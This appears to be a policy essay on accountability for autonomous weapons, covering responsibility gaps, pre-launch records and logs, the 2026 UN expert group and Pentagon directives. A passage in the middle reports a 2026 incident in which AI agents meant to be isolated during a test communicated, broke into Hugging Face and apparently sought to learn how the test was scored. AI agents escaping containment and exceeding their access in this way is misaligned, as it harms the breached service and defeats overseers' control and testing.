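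At least one company has already tried to blame its software for a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because a chatbot on its website had given him wrong advice about fares. The tribunal said the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

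Filler's model is a warship captain whose ship collides with another vessel because of negligence while she is asleep. The navy relieves her of command because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should command, but using it to assign blame could repeat, at a higher rank, the injustice that Elish describes, since a commander who received falsified test results had no more control over the outcome than the crew. But removing an officer from command can be a way to prevent further harm, and need not mean that the officer is wicked.

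### Whom people blame and want to punish

Kneer and Christen's experiment with the story of General Smith partly tested Danaher's retribution gap. In the AI version, participants divided the responsibility between the AI and the general who had sent it. If they had thought that nobody can be responsible for what such a machine does, they should have given everyone low ratings. Kneer and Christen conclude that people have strong retributive dispositions, which conflict with the idea that there may be nobody to blame.

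The participants may have disagreed with Sparrow about who can be responsible, in which case they saw no responsibility gap to be upset about. They were also rating characters in a story, so giving an AI system a high rating had no consequences for anyone.

In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues published two studies with 3,559 participants, who wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm even though they did not credit them with mental states. But the participants did not believe that punishing a machine would deter anyone or deliver retribution, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets, which a court could have taken away as punishment.

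This is a concern because institutions may blame their machines to avoid responsibility. An army could agree that its drone was to blame, scrap the model and leave every officer in place, and some of the public might feel that the army had done something about the harm.

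## Setting limits and keeping records before a weapon is used

People who send a weapon that kills bystanders owe the families an explanation, but they may not be able to give a reliable one unless somebody wrote down the facts before the launch. Examiners can learn some of these facts from wreckage, as they did at Zaporizhzhia, but wreckage will rarely show who approved the flight or what that person knew about the weapon's errors.

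### Five records to make before launch

An army could answer most of an investigator's questions if it fitted the weapon with a protected log and recorded the officer who authorised the launch, the target profile, the software version, the tested error rates, and the limits on area and time.

The officer's name shows who made the decision, and having to sign gives the officer a reason to ask questions first. The signature also gives the army someone convenient to blame. A lieutenant who had two minutes to approve thirty launches could easily become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, so the record should include what the officer had been told and whether they could have refused. The unit should keep the name in its files, under the mission number, rather than in the drone, where an enemy could find it and threaten the officer's family.

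An investigator can tell from the target profile what kind of object the senders meant to attack, and from the software version what the weapon could actually recognise. The army has to keep every version it has flown, since the developer may have replaced the software several times before anyone asks for it. Storage is cheap, but suppliers may not want to hand over their code, and an enemy who obtains the profile learns what to disguise. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a related requirement at the Pentagon, where an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes software teams record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An investigator could learn from these records how engineers wrote a program, but would still need to know which version a particular drone carried.

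Tested error rates help establish what the commander could foresee, but they are probably the most expensive of these records to produce. If the software attacks the wrong object in 1 per cent of scenes, its chance of handling 299 test scenes without a mistake is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent. Engineers therefore need about 300 scenes without a mistake to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. They need the same number again for snow, night and any other condition the weapon will meet, and they have to start again whenever they retrain the software.

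Armies are under pressure to check weapons faster. On 28 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials should complete legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking their troops. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If approvals need no such explanation, officials have a reason to approve requests, and investigators will find fuller records for rejected weapons than for the ones troops used.

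Limits on where and when a weapon can operate show who decided where it could go, and help distinguish a planned strike from a stray one. Tight limits can also reduce the danger to civilians, but they make the weapon less effective militarily, because a drone that must stop searching at 6 a.m. will miss a convoy that arrives at 6:10. Directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their operators intended or, if they cannot, to break it off or ask for further instructions.

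Only a log made in flight can show what the software matched and what was in front of the camera at that moment, but that log is also the easiest record to lose.

### Logs that explode, fall into enemy hands or never existed

A drone usually destroys its log when it hits something, because the memory is close to the warhead. A heavy metal case protects the memory of an airliner's flight recorder in a crash, but the whole recorder weighs about four or five kilograms, which could use up most of a small drone's payload. The drone could instead transmit a short message just before impact. The message would give the defenders little useful warning, but jamming could block it, and without a relay the crew might be too far away to receive it.

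If the warhead fails, the enemy may get the log, and with it the drone's route and perhaps the place where the crew launched it. Encryption reduces this risk if the drone carries only the key that encrypts entries and the key needed to decrypt them stays at headquarters. Nobody can then read the log by taking the drone apart, but the victims' investigators cannot read it either unless the sender chooses to help them.

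A sender who wants to stay hidden will not help investigators and may never have equipped the weapon to keep a log. A rule requiring logs would therefore produce evidence mostly about armies that are already willing to explain their actions.

The launching force's copies of a drone's records survive when the drone explodes. A military prosecutor with access to them could find out in an afternoon who authorised a flight, which software the drone used and what limits were set, while foreign examiners might never learn this. If the drone had no data link, however, the copies contain nothing from after the launch.

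The launching force can also alter its copies after a strike goes wrong. One safeguard is a "hash", a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. An army could number its mission files and give an outside body the hash of each one before launch. The outside body would learn almost nothing about the mission, but if the army later produced the file, anyone could compute the hash again and check that the file was the original. A gap in the numbers would show that a record was missing. The army could still refuse to produce a file, and a matching hash would not show that the officer had filled it in truthfully.

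International courts may be unable to make a state disclose its records. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it.

### Records of the Hugging Face break-in

A civilian case from July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn when the sender cooperates. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

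METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

Ukrainian investigators have had no such help from Russia. But even OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had spoken up, so the records helped to explain the attack but did not prevent it. METR also inferred the motive, and language models can be wrong about their own reasons. A drone's recognition network writes no messages, so even with a complete log, investigators would have to look for a motive among the people who sent the drone.

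### What government experts agreed in September 2026

Armies already record where they lay mines because a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, requires it. The main purpose is to let people clear the mines later, but the rule shows that armies can keep records in wartime.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the same convention. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026). The group decides by consensus, so both Russia and the United States accepted the text.

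The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text for diplomats the following week, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise that control and judgement. It also covers responsibility and accountability, and contains measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which seems to let a commander exercise it by setting limits before launch.

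The wording on control was a compromise. In March the American delegation had opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The March draft kept the principle, which governments had accepted in 2019, that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this on behalf of a coalition of campaign groups.

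France's delegate said work was still needed on legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how to put accountability into practice. An investigator would want records of similar matters: the software version, the limits set on the system, its error rates and who is accountable. The experts have agreed that people remain accountable, but they have not settled much of what those people would have to record.

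Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The elements are not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing statements.

### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

The experts' text then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. The conference gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group could produce a treaty or only a declaration, which no court could enforce.

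Apparent support for new rules depends on what governments are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews. Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, and under the convention a single objection can block a treaty that nearly every state wants.

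Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. Austria argued in September that the technology was spreading too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Without common rules, armies could also keep different records. If one army logs every match and another keeps only the launch time, investigators will be able to explain only the first army's mistakes.

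The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A petrol station is not military by nature, even if an army uses it. Under this rule, a target profile that listed petrol pumps or propane tanks would be strong evidence of a breach, and investigators would not need to establish what the commander believed about the station. But the rule would also stop an army from sending such a weapon against a civilian warehouse full of enemy shells.

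In September, the American delegation gave mainly practical reasons for continuing to talk. It said the experts had not had enough time to agree on how existing law applies to these weapons, or on when a modified system needs a new review. It asked for more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. These are real difficulties, especially for software that changes every few weeks. But negotiators could work on them while drafting a treaty, so they do not explain why the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules.

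Russia told the same meeting that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Russia is right that existing law forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations. But if each state chooses its own form of control, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether a crew had control of its weapon.

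Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction at the conference but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The Antena 3 article also lists France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would accept something else if others disagreed, so it may have been looking for a result that could pass.

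Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia unless it joined. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding agreement within the convention is still possible.

### The American directive after its deadline

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised version seems to have been published by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the Pentagon's latest plans on 2 December and did not mention a revised directive. The 2023 version therefore appears to still be in force.

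Officials may have revised the directive quietly, though. The Pentagon did not announce the new doctrine on choosing targets that it approved in April, and outsiders learned of it when Bloomberg reviewed the document in June. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces Bloomberg's report, which quotes the doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days if the directive changes, but the public might still not learn of the change.

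Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these approvals if there is an urgent military need. Engineers must also retest a system after changes to how it operates. A revision that weakened these requirements would leave investigators with fewer records of what the army knew about a weapon.

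The Pentagon has been more definite about its timetable for using autonomous weapons. At the end of September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent reports should begin operating by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has orders to speed up fielding "autonomous fires", among other systems, by the 2028 financial year. Congress will have some influence, because the Senate must confirm the commander and some of the command's planned budget powers may need legislation.

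### Notifying a legislature

Malik and colleagues propose that a government should notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous operation. They designed the rule for offensive cyber weapons that could affect civilian infrastructure, but governments could adapt it for drones. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who authorised the operation and had weighed the expected harm to civilians. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. Committee members could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted finding.

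This would put a copy of the main facts outside the government's control. But a government could authorise a strike on Monday morning, carry it out that afternoon and write the notice on Wednesday, after learning that civilians had died. To prevent this, officials would have to deposit the notice before launch, even if the committee did not read it until later.

Malik and colleagues also found that most committees could not lawfully receive such a notice. They compared oversight bodies in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States. Several of the laws that give these bodies access to secrets also bar them from examining particular operations. In Britain, for instance, the intelligence committee cannot examine an operation until the prime minister agrees that it is over. Only the American intelligence committees could receive a notice, and only for operations under intelligence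 law, not ordinary military ones. The researchers interpreted the statutes themselves and checked their readings with a language model, not a second human expert.

Malik and colleagues suggest Canada's law as a model. A Canadian minister can postpone the review of an operation in progress if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and allow it once the operation ends. This seems a sensible compromise, but it would still fail if the duty to notify began only when officials had formally established who was in command, because they could avoid the duty by never establishing this. Malik and colleagues therefore want the duty to begin with the authorisation.

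American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 48 hours about certain sensitive operations, so a 72-hour deadline is not unrealistic. But that category mainly covers attempts to kill or capture specific individuals. A drone that searches an area for a type of object does not target a specific individual, so its launch might not count, even though a committee would have more reason to ask about it.

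It would be better to notify a legislature whenever commanders approve a new combination of weapon, target profile and area than to notify it of every launch. In a large war, an army might send out 500 drones a day, and nobody would read that many notices. If the army approved drones to hunt for propane tanks in a city, a committee would learn of the approval and could object to the whole practice. The Pentagon already has to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It could easily add these combinations to that report, but crews might have been launching the drones for months before the report arrived.
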